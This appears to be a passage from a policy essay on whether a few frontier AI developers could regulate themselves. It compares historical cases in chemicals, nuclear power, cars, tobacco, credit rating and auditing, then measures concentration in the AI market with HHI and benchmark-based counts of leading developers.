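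The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Its pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member for persistent violations, but it never did during the 1990s.

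In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The sample had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and because members were large, they owned about a third of the facilities. The emissions data came from a federal register to which facilities must report toxic chemical releases.

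A raw comparison of tonnages would have been misleading, so King and Lenox made two adjustments. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by the inverse of the amount whose accidental release triggers an emergency report. The limit is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit in its branch of the industry that year:

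relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − predicted weighted emissions

King and Lenox standardised the differences so that they could compare facilities in different branches. A positive score means a facility is dirtier than others of its size and type, and a company's score is the average of its facilities' scores, weighted by facility size. They then compared the yearly change in members' and non-members' emissions, taking account of company size, public visibility and how far each company specialised in chemicals.

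Larger and better-known companies were more likely to belong, as were those that specialised in chemicals. This fits Olson's argument that the members with most at stake will carry a collective effort. But companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were also more likely to belong. King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members, and Lenox later described weak evidence that members improved more slowly.

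This comparison has a weakness, because the companies that joined may have been those that found pollution hardest to cut. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, corrected for this with data on 1,523 firms and 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used factors that would affect whether a company joined but would not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme, but that pressure would not by itself make the Louisiana plant cleaner.

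Membership still didn't reduce pollution. The 95 percent confidence interval for its effect on toxic air emissions per employee ran from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. In several versions of the analysis, members' emissions rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to those of comparable non-members. Membership had no clear benefit even though members' plants were, on average, in more concentrated branches of the industry (as measured by the HHI), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger report.

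Andrew King, a critic of Responsible Care, and Michael Barnett studied share prices and found that after the programme began, accidents at participating companies did less damage to the rest of the industry. The Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* describes King's concern that such programmes may win more trust than they deserve. Responsible Care is a problem for the shared-reputation argument, which assumes that firms protect their common name by behaving better, because chemical companies protected theirs while polluting as much as they would have anyway.

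Lenox explains the result by dividing the participants into two groups. Leaders such as Dow and DuPont did the work because they had the most to lose if the programme collapsed. Laggards joined for the legal and public-relations protection and changed little. Many smaller companies stayed out, and Lenox suspects that this did little harm because the public paid them little attention. Small companies that stayed out of a pact to withhold a dangerous AI capability could do more harm.

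As a remedy, Lenox proposes monitoring members and expelling those that don't comply. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes using data on more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members, which Lenox presents as a likely but unproven explanation.

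The chemical industry later took a similar step. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, it added outside verification and a system for disciplining members after King and Lenox published their results. King reports that members then became more likely to have environmental management systems that reduce toxic waste. King took part in the research being described, and adoption of these systems is less direct evidence than a fall in emissions. Still, the improvement followed a change in enforcement, while the industry continued to have far more than a handful of firms.

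### Nuclear power, where 27 members were enough

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is probably the best evidence that self-regulation doesn't require a small number of firms. American utilities founded it in 1979, after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect each plant, and reports what they find to the company's chief executive. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, prepared in about 2007, counts 27 members. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO.

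By the standards of the theory, 27 firms is a large group. They form 351 pairs, and in the basic model of repeated dealing they would need a discount factor of at least 0.96 to sustain cooperation.

The utilities that founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 hardly competed with one another. A typical American utility then had a legal monopoly in its own territory, and a state commission set its prices. A utility that skimped on safety couldn't use the savings to win its neighbour's customers, so the gain from cheating that the economists' models depend on was mostly absent. Some states opened electricity generation to competition from the late 1990s, and many reactors now sell power in wholesale markets. INPO was about twenty years old when that change began, and the utilities remained members.

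INPO's members also had unusually similar interests. The NRC's report attributes their commitment to their recognizing that one utility's actions affect all the others, since a second serious accident could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Safety often paid for itself too. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, and 1998 research at MIT linked INPO's work to fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full output. A safer reactor usually sells more electricity, whereas an AI developer that delays a model for further testing can't sell that model in the meantime.

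Even so, INPO met resistance. Slides on its history published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, record that some members challenged it during its first five years, and that senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority. INPO also had the backing of a regulator, the NRC, which can fine an operator or close a plant. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's audit office, notes that INPO has no legal authority over utilities and that the industry didn't create it to replace the NRC. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a member, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

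The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are far more intrusive than the NRC's and credited INPO with today's high standards. The United States has had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since 1979. But it is hard to determine how much INPO itself improved safety, because every operator belongs and there are no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe this as a general difficulty in concentrated industries, where almost all firms typically adopt a programme at the same time. Self-regulation is therefore hardest to study in the industries where having few firms might help it most, and the measured failure of Responsible Care may make self-regulation look worse than it is overall.

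INPO's membership could soon be less complete. Dozens of companies now want to build new kinds of reactor. Many were founded by technology entrepreneurs, and most have never built a reactor. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers, though others said they might. Some of the newcomers doubt that rules developed for large conventional plants suit small ones. Insurers may still push them towards INPO, because insurers use its practices when deciding whether to cover a plant and at what price.

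Aviation is a better test of whether rivals can cooperate, since airlines compete for the same passengers. Simpson and colleagues conclude from aviation and nuclear power that voluntary safety initiatives can play an important part in governing frontier AI by using developers' expertise and resources. This argument doesn't depend on there being few developers. A larger industry can also pool knowledge, and may have more incidents to learn from. Simpson and colleagues address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators, so they don't expect industry bodies to govern frontier AI alone.

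Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, were more doubtful. They examined seven American security compliance regimes, including those for nuclear power and chemicals, for lessons on protecting frontier AI. They thought competitive pressure and inconsistent approaches raise questions about whether self-regulation is adequate. Both positions are consistent with the record of nuclear power and aviation, where companies cooperated to prevent accidents that none of them wanted. That record is not evidence that rivals will hold back a product that customers want to buy.

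### What often comes with small numbers

None of these studies compares industries that differ in the number of firms but are otherwise alike, so they cannot isolate the effect of that number. Where self-regulation works among a few large firms, the reason may be other features that those industries tend to share.

The Australian industry department told the Taskforce that self-regulation has a better chance with few participants and a large, well-structured trade association, since this helps with costs, participation and enforcement. A good association can provide much of this help in a larger industry too, as INPO does. But organisation alone was not enough to reduce pollution in the chemical industry, even though the Chemical Manufacturers Association dated back to 1872 and its members produced most of the industry's output.

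Similar interests matter at least as much as a small number of firms, and a small group doesn't always have them. Tasman expected firms to agree most easily when they make similar products with similar technology. The 27 operators of large reactors fit that description quite well. In contrast, telecommunications companies told the Taskforce that established operators had a commercial interest in delaying new codes because the existing arrangements suited them. An incumbent and one challenger may therefore find it harder to agree than two dozen companies with similar interests.

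Having few members can even make sanctions harder to use. The Motor Trades Association of Australia complained that companies that broke the industry's voluntary codes could drop out and carry on as before. Expelling a company that is happy to leave doesn't punish it, and it weakens the scheme more if the company is large. A programme with 160 members loses little by expelling one, but an AI standards body with four equal members would lose a quarter of its coverage, and the other three would face an outsider as large as any of them. Fines could avoid this problem, but Lenox warns that they are likely to raise antitrust concerns.

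The threat of regulation is probably the most important of these features, and an industry of any size can face it. ASIC told the Taskforce that firms had generally developed comprehensive schemes only when they faced a real threat of government intervention. Nash likewise found that American trade associations' environmental codes emerged in industries that the public and government saw as unsafe or untrustworthy. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered recommending a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chair, Bill Reilly, told Claims Journal (2010) that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation. A handful of AI developers would have less reason to restrain themselves if they stopped expecting governments to step in, even if no new competitor appeared.

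## Concentrated industries whose self-regulation failed

Self-regulation failed among American car makers, cigarette companies, credit rating agencies and audit firms, even though a handful of companies did nearly all the business in each industry. In all four, companies publicly promised to behave well, and the government eventually replaced those promises with law. Four cases can't establish how often self-regulation fails in concentrated industries, but they do show that concentration isn't enough to make it work, and the details suggest why.

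### Car makers and smog

In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust. The car companies chose to handle the problem through their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, whose members built 99 percent of the cars, trucks and buses made in the United States. Its most important members were General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. A Chrysler vice-president said in 1955 that when the public interest was at stake, companies could sometimes solve a problem faster by sharing knowledge than by competing.

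The fullest account of what they did next is a confidential Justice Department memorandum, which Representative Phillip Burton published in the Congressional Record (1971). It sets out a prosecutor's case that no court tested, but much of it consists of the companies' own letters and minutes.

In July 1955 the companies agreed to license their pollution-control patents to one another free of charge. Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act* lists eleven manufacturers and three suppliers as signatories. If a member bought a patent for more than $300, any other member had to share the cost to use it. If a member licensed an outsider's invention, the others could license it at the same royalty. A company that invented a better device therefore gained no lead over its rivals, and an outside inventor in effect faced a single buyer. In January 1958 the association's engineering committee reaffirmed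 that the companies would announce any device together and start fitting it on the same date.

In 1959 General Motors found that a simple valve, which military vehicles had used since before the Second World War, stopped most of the fumes escaping from a car's crankcase. These fumes made up about a quarter of the car's pollution, and the valve would cost the buyer about $10. The carmakers agreed to fit it to 1961 models, but only in California. According to an American Motors memo, announcing this before a state hearing might slow down regulation. In January 1961, American Motors and Studebaker-Packard were willing to fit the valve to all their 1962 cars nationwide, but neither did. The companies waited until the 1963 models, and agreed to that only after a senator and the federal health secretary threatened legislation.

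The car makers also policed their agreement. Chrysler had found it could meet California's exhaust standard with cheap engine changes. In 1961 one of its engineers, Charles Heinen, told a Du Pont manager that the rest of the industry would punish Chrysler if it sought the state's approval. Chrysler applied anyway in October 1963 and sold about 1,000 of the modified cars to Los Angeles County. The other companies considered this a breach, and by February 1964 a Chrysler manager was telling Ford that the company wanted to return to a cooperative effort. Ford's president wrote on the report of their meeting that Chrysler was "playing us as suckers".

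Companies outside the agreement ended the delay. California law required exhaust controls on new cars one year after the state approved two devices. In March 1964 the car makers announced that they were aiming for the 1967 models, although Ford was privately preparing for 1966 and an internal memo recommended keeping 1967 as its "public posture". In June the state approved four devices, all from firms outside the car industry. Within two months the car makers promised to fit their own systems to most of their 1966 California models. Outsiders usually threaten collective restraint, but this agreement held back pollution controls, so the public benefited when outsiders undermined it.

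The Justice Department sued the carmakers in January 1969 under the main US law against agreements among competitors, which would also govern a pact among AI developers. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, reports that an 18-month grand jury investigation had ended without an indictment and that the companies refused any settlement that admitted liability. In October 1969 the judge approved a settlement with no such admission. The Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982) says the settlement barred the four companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls or conspiring to present a united front to regulators. The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) kept the ban on agreements to delay devices but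 allowed lawful joint research, and was to expire after five years. The Clean Air Act of 1970 had already replaced the voluntary programme with federal deadlines.

The industry always denied wrongdoing. According to The Pop History Dig, its lawyer, Lloyd Cutler, told the court he knew of no earlier case against an industry for sharing technology to solve a public health problem. The defence has some force. The association's patent manager testified that a common date might have hurried some companies and held others back. When states and cities sued for harm from the pollution, they conceded that their case didn't depend on proving any specific delay, according to the 1973 ruling *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. But it is hard to see the crankcase valve as an example of cooperation speeding things up, because the valve on every 1963 model was the same one Californians had been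 getting for two years.

### Cigarette makers and their research committee

Six companies made almost all American cigarettes in 1953, when studies linking smoking to lung cancer began to alarm the public. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, the chief executives of all but one of the major companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 15 December. The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton helped them form the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they announced less than three weeks after the meeting in a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". Fourteen tobacco companies and trade associations sponsored the advertisement, which appeared in more than 400 newspapers and was aimed at some 43 million people, according to the archival note *Jan. 4, 1954 : TIRC Announced*.

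Time reported that week that the companies had declared people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to pay jointly for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", run by a scientist of high reputation and advised by scientists with no stake in the industry, according to the text reproduced in TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The statement didn't commit any company to change its cigarettes or sell fewer of them.

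The committee gave grants to scientists and coordinated the industry's public relations. By 1958 the companies had conceded that one body could not easily do both, according to SNAC's *New York (State). Dept. of Law*, so they set up the Tobacco Institute to handle publicity. The research side later took the name Council for Tobacco Research. According to PBS, the committee was meant from the start to insist that nobody had proved that smoking causes disease. Judge Gladys Kessler, who heard the federal government's case against the companies, called the committee "a sophisticated public relations vehicle", as TobaccoTactics notes.

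The cigarette companies cooperated successfully. They organised their research committee within weeks and kept the arrangement going for more than four decades. The absence of one major manufacturer, Liggett & Myers, did little damage, because a company outside the committee could not profit at the members' expense. It would lose as much as they would if smokers believed the cancer findings.

According to Olson's theory, joint research is also the easiest type of cooperation. How easily the companies raised the money had no bearing on whether they would act on the results. Congress required warning labels on cigarette packets from 1966. In 1998 a settlement with 46 states dissolved the Council and the Institute and committed the largest companies to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. Federal health regulators gained authority over cigarettes only in 2009.

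### Three rating agencies that didn't hold the line

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, with AAA as the safest grade. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* (2010) reports that about 100 agencies exist worldwide but that, by some accounts, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issue 98 percent of ratings and collect 90 percent of the revenue. Even if the three had split that revenue equally, the HHI would have been at least 2,700, above the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

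Investors once paid for credit ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. Photocopiers made the manuals easy to copy, so the agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated, according to VoxEU. This gave the agencies a reason to please those companies. The usual counterargument was that ratings would be worthless if investors stopped trusting them, and studies of corporate bonds in the twentieth century found that ratings predicted defaults reasonably well.

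The rating agencies' promises took the form of a voluntary code. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published principles for rating agencies in 2003. Several agencies said that more detail would help, so in 2004 IOSCO drafted a code as a model for the agencies' own codes (IOSCO, 2008). The agencies were regulating themselves with a text that regulators had written, and they could depart from it if they explained why. In 2006 European regulators reported on whether the agencies were complying, and the United States passed a reform act (Oxera, 2018). The act required agencies to register but barred the government from regulating how they arrived at their ratings.

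Meanwhile the rating agencies were giving AAA grades to securities built from risky home loans. A few investment banks arranged many of these deals, and a bank that disliked one agency's standards could take its business to another. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* attributes the inaccurate ratings to factors including the agencies' pursuit of market share, pressure from the banks, poor models and too few staff. Moody's and S&P began downgrading the securities in large numbers in July 2007, and eventually cut to junk more than 90 percent of the AAA ratings they had given to subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 2007.

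Of the four cases, this one is the most damaging to the claim that a small number of firms can restrain themselves, because it involved only three rating agencies. Being strict would have been less risky for each agency if the other two were also strict. In the basic model of repeated dealing, three equal firms can keep an understanding to stay strict fairly easily. Stigler's work on secret discounts suggests one reason why no such understanding held. Every mortgage security was different and the rating models were complicated, so an agency that relaxed its standards to win a deal could plausibly say that it had reached a different judgement.

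IOSCO revised its code for credit rating agencies in May 2008, but only the financial crisis persuaded regulators that a code wasn't enough, Investment Executive reports. The European Union made registration and supervision compulsory in 2009, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a dedicated office to examine the agencies every year. The US government also sued S&P, as White notes in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*. S&P settled in 2015 for about $1.4 billion. The same three agencies still dominate the business.

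### Auditors who reviewed one another

Public companies must have an outside accountant check their books. Eight large firms led this work in the 1970s, and mergers had reduced them to five by 1998. The four that remained after 2002 audited about 78 percent of US public companies, which accounted for 99 percent of all public companies' sales.

After congressional hearings in the mid-1970s, the accountants' professional body offered self-regulation as an alternative to legislation, much as film, comics and television companies did with their content codes. It set up a section for firms that audit public companies, which had about 1,200 members, and an independent panel, the Public Oversight Board, to oversee it. The board's final report (2002) describes two main safeguards. The first was peer review, in which outside accountants tested whether a firm was following its own quality-control system.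 The second was a review of lawsuits that accused a member firm of a failed audit.

The small number of firms weakened the arrangement, because when five large firms review each other, a reviewer that issues a harsh report can expect one in return. In economists' models, this kind of retaliation punishes firms that cheat, but it can also punish a firm for being strict. The Board couldn't easily correct for this because the profession funded the Board's work. In 2000 the accountants' body refused to fund special reviews of whether the largest firms were independent of their clients.

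Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. The year before, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, slightly more than half of it for non-audit work. A month after the bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed a peer review by Deloitte & Touche. The rating agencies did no better. According to Brookings, Moody's kept Enron at a respectable rating until the week it collapsed.

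The system then collapsed quickly. The SEC and the profession drew up plans for a new structure without consulting the Public Oversight Board. The Board voted on 20 January 2002 to dissolve, citing that exclusion in its resolution, and closed on 1 May. That same month the GAO published *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a status report on recommendations for improving the self-regulatory system.

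In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set audit standards, inspect firms and discipline them. The board is a private non-profit, but the SEC appoints its five members and approves its rules and budget. The Center for Audit Quality (2021) stresses that the board is not a self-regulatory organisation. Senator Paul Sarbanes, quoted in the SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors*, described the change as a shift from peer review to "an outside independent objective body".

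### The ability to cooperate and the purpose of cooperating

| | What the firms did together | Who bore most of the harm | Who paid the firms | What failure cost the firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car makers | Delayed pollution controls, according to prosecutors | People breathing the air | Car buyers | A settlement without damages, then stricter law |
| Cigarette makers | Disputed the evidence on cancer | Their own customers | Smokers | Little for decades, then about $206 billion |
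| Rating agencies | Adopted a voluntary code but competed on leniency | Investors and the wider economy | Issuers of the bonds | Large settlements, but no loss of dominance |
| Audit firms | Ran a lenient system of mutual review | Investors and employees | The companies they audited | One firm destroyed, while its rivals took its clients |

Only the rating agencies clearly failed to cooperate. The car and cigarette companies cooperated very well, but against the public interest. The auditors fall in between, because they ran a working programme for 25 years but made it too lenient to catch the failures that mattered.

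The theory predicts this. The firms' joint gain from their agreement cancels out of the condition for repeated dealing, so the threshold is the same whether they gain by preventing accidents or by keeping a $10 valve off the market. The first premise of the case for self-regulation, that fewer firms can more easily agree on restraint and keep to it, is therefore incomplete. Fewer firms can also more easily agree on delay or on a story for the public, and what they agree on depends on their interests.

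The firms' interests depended heavily on their customers. A car buyer who spent $10 on an emissions valve got only a tiny share of the cleaner air, so General Motors and Ford had no reason to expect that fitting one would increase sales. Banks wanted AAA ratings from the rating agencies they paid, and Enron's managers wanted their auditor to approve their accounts. None of these customers would have rewarded a firm for being stricter, and some would have switched to a competitor.

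*Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance*, an essay by the legal scholar Stephen Maurer in The Regulatory Review, takes a more favourable view of concentrated industries. Maurer argues that private standards work best in oligopolies, where a few companies limit competition on price but still compete on quality and reputation. Big customers, such as retailers, can press suppliers with high fixed costs and thin margins to meet a standard. He credits such initiatives with a 97 percent fall in dolphin deaths worldwide.

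I don't think the four failures refute this, because the same mechanism was at work in at least one of them. Investment banks were such big customers of the rating agencies that they could push them for easier ratings, and they did. A supermarket chain pushes fishing companies toward stricter standards because its shoppers care about dolphins and can easily go to another shop. Maurer also warns that where an industry suppresses competition altogether, its executives can do more or less as they like. The car makers came close to suppressing competition over pollution, and they used that freedom to delay action on it.

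If this is right, the number of AI developers will not tell us much about how they would act together. When a safeguard mainly protects people other than a developer's customers, those customers seem more like car buyers, who have little reason to demand protection for others, than like a supermarket worried about its reputation.

### If the catastrophe would also hit the developers

The best reply to these examples is that the companies mostly hurt other people. Automakers contributed to smog in Los Angeles while their executives lived around Detroit, and rating agencies' bad ratings cost investors their savings. If an AI system escaped human control, or helped someone start a pandemic, the people who built it could die along with everyone else. Developers would then have a selfish reason to prevent these disasters, and doing so would be easier because there are few of them.

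I find this fairly convincing for the worst outcomes. It gives developers a common interest that the car makers never had and that doesn't depend on what customers will pay for. But a shared danger doesn't remove the temptation to skimp on safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, every team loses everything in a disaster, yet teams still take risks when they care enough about beating their rivals. A developer who expects a competitor to build the same system less carefully may even see going faster as the safer choice.

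Arthur Andersen's collapse shows the danger of relying too much on self-interest. The firm had about $9 billion in annual revenue, and its failure at Enron, a client that paid it $52 million in 2000, destroyed it. Andersen had a very strong financial reason to be careful. But the fees were certain and immediate, while collapse must have seemed remote, and the staff who handled Enron were not weighing the whole firm's survival each time they approved Enron's accounts. An AI company's staff could make the same mistake about a much larger risk.

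The reply also depends on developers believing in the danger, and belief may not be enough. In January 1954 the car industry's pollution committee visited Los Angeles, and Ate Up With Motor reports that the smog quickly made its members "believers" in a problem they had not taken very seriously. Ten years later the industry was still trying to put off exhaust controls by another year. Carmakers could see the smog, but AI developers would have to hold back because of a catastrophe that has not happened, and they disagree about how likely it is.

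Many harms from AI would also pose no threat to its developers' lives. If criminals use a model to defraud pensioners or break into a hospital's computers, the victims bear most of the loss, as they did in the older industries. An agreement that developers reached because they feared for their own lives would not necessarily cover such harms.

The nuclear utilities are the closest precedent for an industry that feared its own accidents, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) only after Three Mile Island. That accident frightened every operator but was small enough for the industry to survive. AI developers might respond just as well to a comparable accident, but the argument that fear will lead them to regulate themselves depends on a catastrophe so large that there might be no industry left to reform.

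## How concentrated frontier AI is, and how to define the market

Frontier AI looks fragmented or tightly concentrated depending on what one counts. By number of models released, its HHI in 2025 was about 490, roughly what twenty equal firms would produce. But in November 2026 only three developers had a model within six points of the top score on one widely used ranking. The second premise of the case for self-regulation, that a few firms make frontier AI, is therefore true only under some definitions of the market, and the right definition depends on what the firms would be holding back.

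### What buyers would switch to, and who could do the harm

Competition authorities define a market by asking what buyers would switch to. In the usual test, they imagine that one company controls every product in a proposed market and raises its prices slightly, typically by 5 percent. If the increase would lose money because too many buyers would leave, the proposed market is too narrow, so the authorities add the closest substitute and repeat the test. The share of sales the company can lose before the increase becomes unprofitable depends on its profit margin. If half the price of each extra sale is profit, a 5 percent increase raises total profit only if the company loses less than 0.05/(0.05 + 0.50), or about 9 percent, of its sales.

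This test probably gives a wide market for everyday tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports in *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at roughly half the cost per task. A business that sorts invoices with Claude could switch to Kimi if Claude's price rose, but a bank that refuses to run Chinese software couldn't, so Kimi may not be in that bank's market.

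The bank's purchasing policy would not stop a criminal from using Kimi to attack it. For collective restraint, the relevant developers are those whose models could cause the harm that the group wants to prevent. The authorities' procedure adapts quite easily to this. It would start with the companies that are willing to hold back, add any outsider that could still cause the harm, and repeat until no remaining outsider could.

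Either test can count a company that the other leaves out. A start-up that sells legal software built on Claude may compete with Anthropic for law firms, but it can't train a frontier model, so a pact on training can work without it. A developer that keeps its most capable model for internal use has no market share from that model, but thieves could still steal it.

### Counting models

The lowest concentration figures come from counting releases. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration at each stage of the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished models, using data from the research group Epoch AI for the models. The developer-level index of about 490 for 2025 comes from this paper. Grouping the same kind of data by country gives an index of about 5,539 for 2026, close to what an even split between two countries would produce.

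That contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the two figures are for different years and the later one, which Akimitsu calls provisional, covers only 23 models, released up to July. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American organisations released 68. Those two shares alone give a country index of about 4,040, which is the fairer comparison with 490. Some of the gap is also arithmetic, because combining two companies' shares, a and b, into one country share always adds 2ab to the index. The country figure is relevant to restraint only if a government can make its developers act together.

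Counting models understates concentration at the top because it gives every model equal weight. A small model that runs on a phone adds as much to its developer's share as one that took most of a company's computing power for months. And 164 models can't all have been near the frontier. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* records that this Google model ranked 9th of 188 when it came out in May 2026 but later fell to 44th of 242, tied with eight others. An index of releases mostly measures which developers release the most models, which is a poor guide to who could build the next dangerous system.

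### Usage, revenue and computing power

Usage is a little more concentrated than releases. Akimitsu calculates an index of 1,149, well below the US threshold of 1,800 for high concentration, from requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models in one place. On 20 July 2026 the largest provider had 19 percent of requests and no other reached 16. If the requests are grouped by country instead, the index is about 5,400, because about 66 percent go to Chinese models and 33 percent to American ones.

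OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, since people who choose such a service want to be able to switch. Anyone who uses ChatGPT through OpenAI's own app is missing from the data. Measuring by volume also gives cheap models more weight than measuring by sales would. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI charges four times as much for the same amount of text from GPT-6.2 Astra as from the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Two developers with equal volume could therefore have very different sales.

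Revenue shares would correct for this, but nobody outside the companies can calculate them reliably. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell AI, while Google and Meta put their models into search, advertising and social media. Anyone building an index of AI revenue has to guess how much of Google's search income to credit to Gemini.

Computing power has a different problem as a measure of concentration, because the companies that own it are often not the ones that train on it. The nearest figure is Akimitsu's index of 1,410 for cloud services, which the paper labels a proxy for installed capacity, but cloud revenue includes much ordinary business computing. Even a perfect index of ownership would count chips that Anthropic uses to train Claude as Amazon's and Google's. For a pact on training, use is a better measure than ownership because the developer decides whether to start a run, although the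 owner could refuse to host it.

The same market can look much more or less concentrated depending on whether concentration is measured by models released, revenue or capability. In an invented example, three leading developers and five smaller ones release 40 models in a year. The smaller developers release more models each, but the leaders earn most of the revenue, and only the leaders can build a model that breaks into well-defended networks.

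| What one counts | Three leaders | Five smaller developers | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released | 3, 3 and 4 | 6 each | 1,338 |
| Revenue | 45%, 30% and 15% | 2% each | 3,170 |
| Ability to build the dangerous model, counted equally | All three | None | 3,333 |

The same industry is moderately concentrated by releases and highly concentrated by revenue or capability. The revenue and capability indexes are similar now, but they would diverge if one of the smaller developers caught up with the three leaders. The capability index would immediately drop to 2,500, and a pact among the three leaders would no longer be enough to keep a dangerous model from being released. The revenue index would stay at 3,170 until customers responded.

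### Legal thresholds

Lawmakers have mostly set a fixed threshold of training compute instead of ranking developers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, used 10^26. California's SB 53 also uses 10^26, and counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. It requires a safety framework only from frontier developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

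Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the European rules implicitly depend on a small group of leading companies that officials already know and can watch. The worry in early 2025 was that progress would come less from pretraining, the initial run on huge amounts of text, and more from letting models reason for longer before they answer. Many more companies could then make frontier models, some without crossing the threshold in the European rules.

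A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as a definition of the frontier. GPT-4 passed the European threshold in 2023 and would still count today, although its successors surpassed it long ago. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross the threshold, so the legal definition will tend to show an industry becoming less concentrated even if the leaders are extending their lead. The Californian revenue test, by contrast, can exclude developers of highly capable models. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and an extremely capable model would not have to write a framework, and a developer that gives its model away may never reach the $500 million threshold.

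### Who is near the top

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-point gap equals about six months of progress.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index in November 2026 (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The best score was 173, according to Epoch AI's model pages. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166 in October, so a cut-off of seven points below the best score also includes Google. Including xAI, whose July model scored 155, would require a cut-off of 18 points, which is more than a year of progress at the usual rate.

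Small differences on this scale mean little, because Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results come in. Claude Fable 5.1 had a score of 164 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 166 by late October. Converting points into months is also rough. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI measured that gap as a lag of four months, while the long-run trend would imply seven.

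Artificial Analysis publishes a separate Intelligence Index, which gives more weight to office work, coding and science. Claude Fable 5.2 again led in November, with a score of 65 (Voss, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon 60. In July, on an older version of the index, the leading scores were 60 for Anthropic, 59 for OpenAI, 57 for Moonshot and 54 for xAI.

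| Distance from the leader | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic |
| 3 points | Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 6 points | Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, xAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |

With a nine-point cutoff, the July list also included Zhipu and Meta, for a total of six developers. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had scored above 50 in early June, but all six had by mid-July. If each developer above 50 is assigned an equal market share, the HHI fell from 5,000 to 1,667 in six weeks, from far above the threshold for high concentration to just below it.

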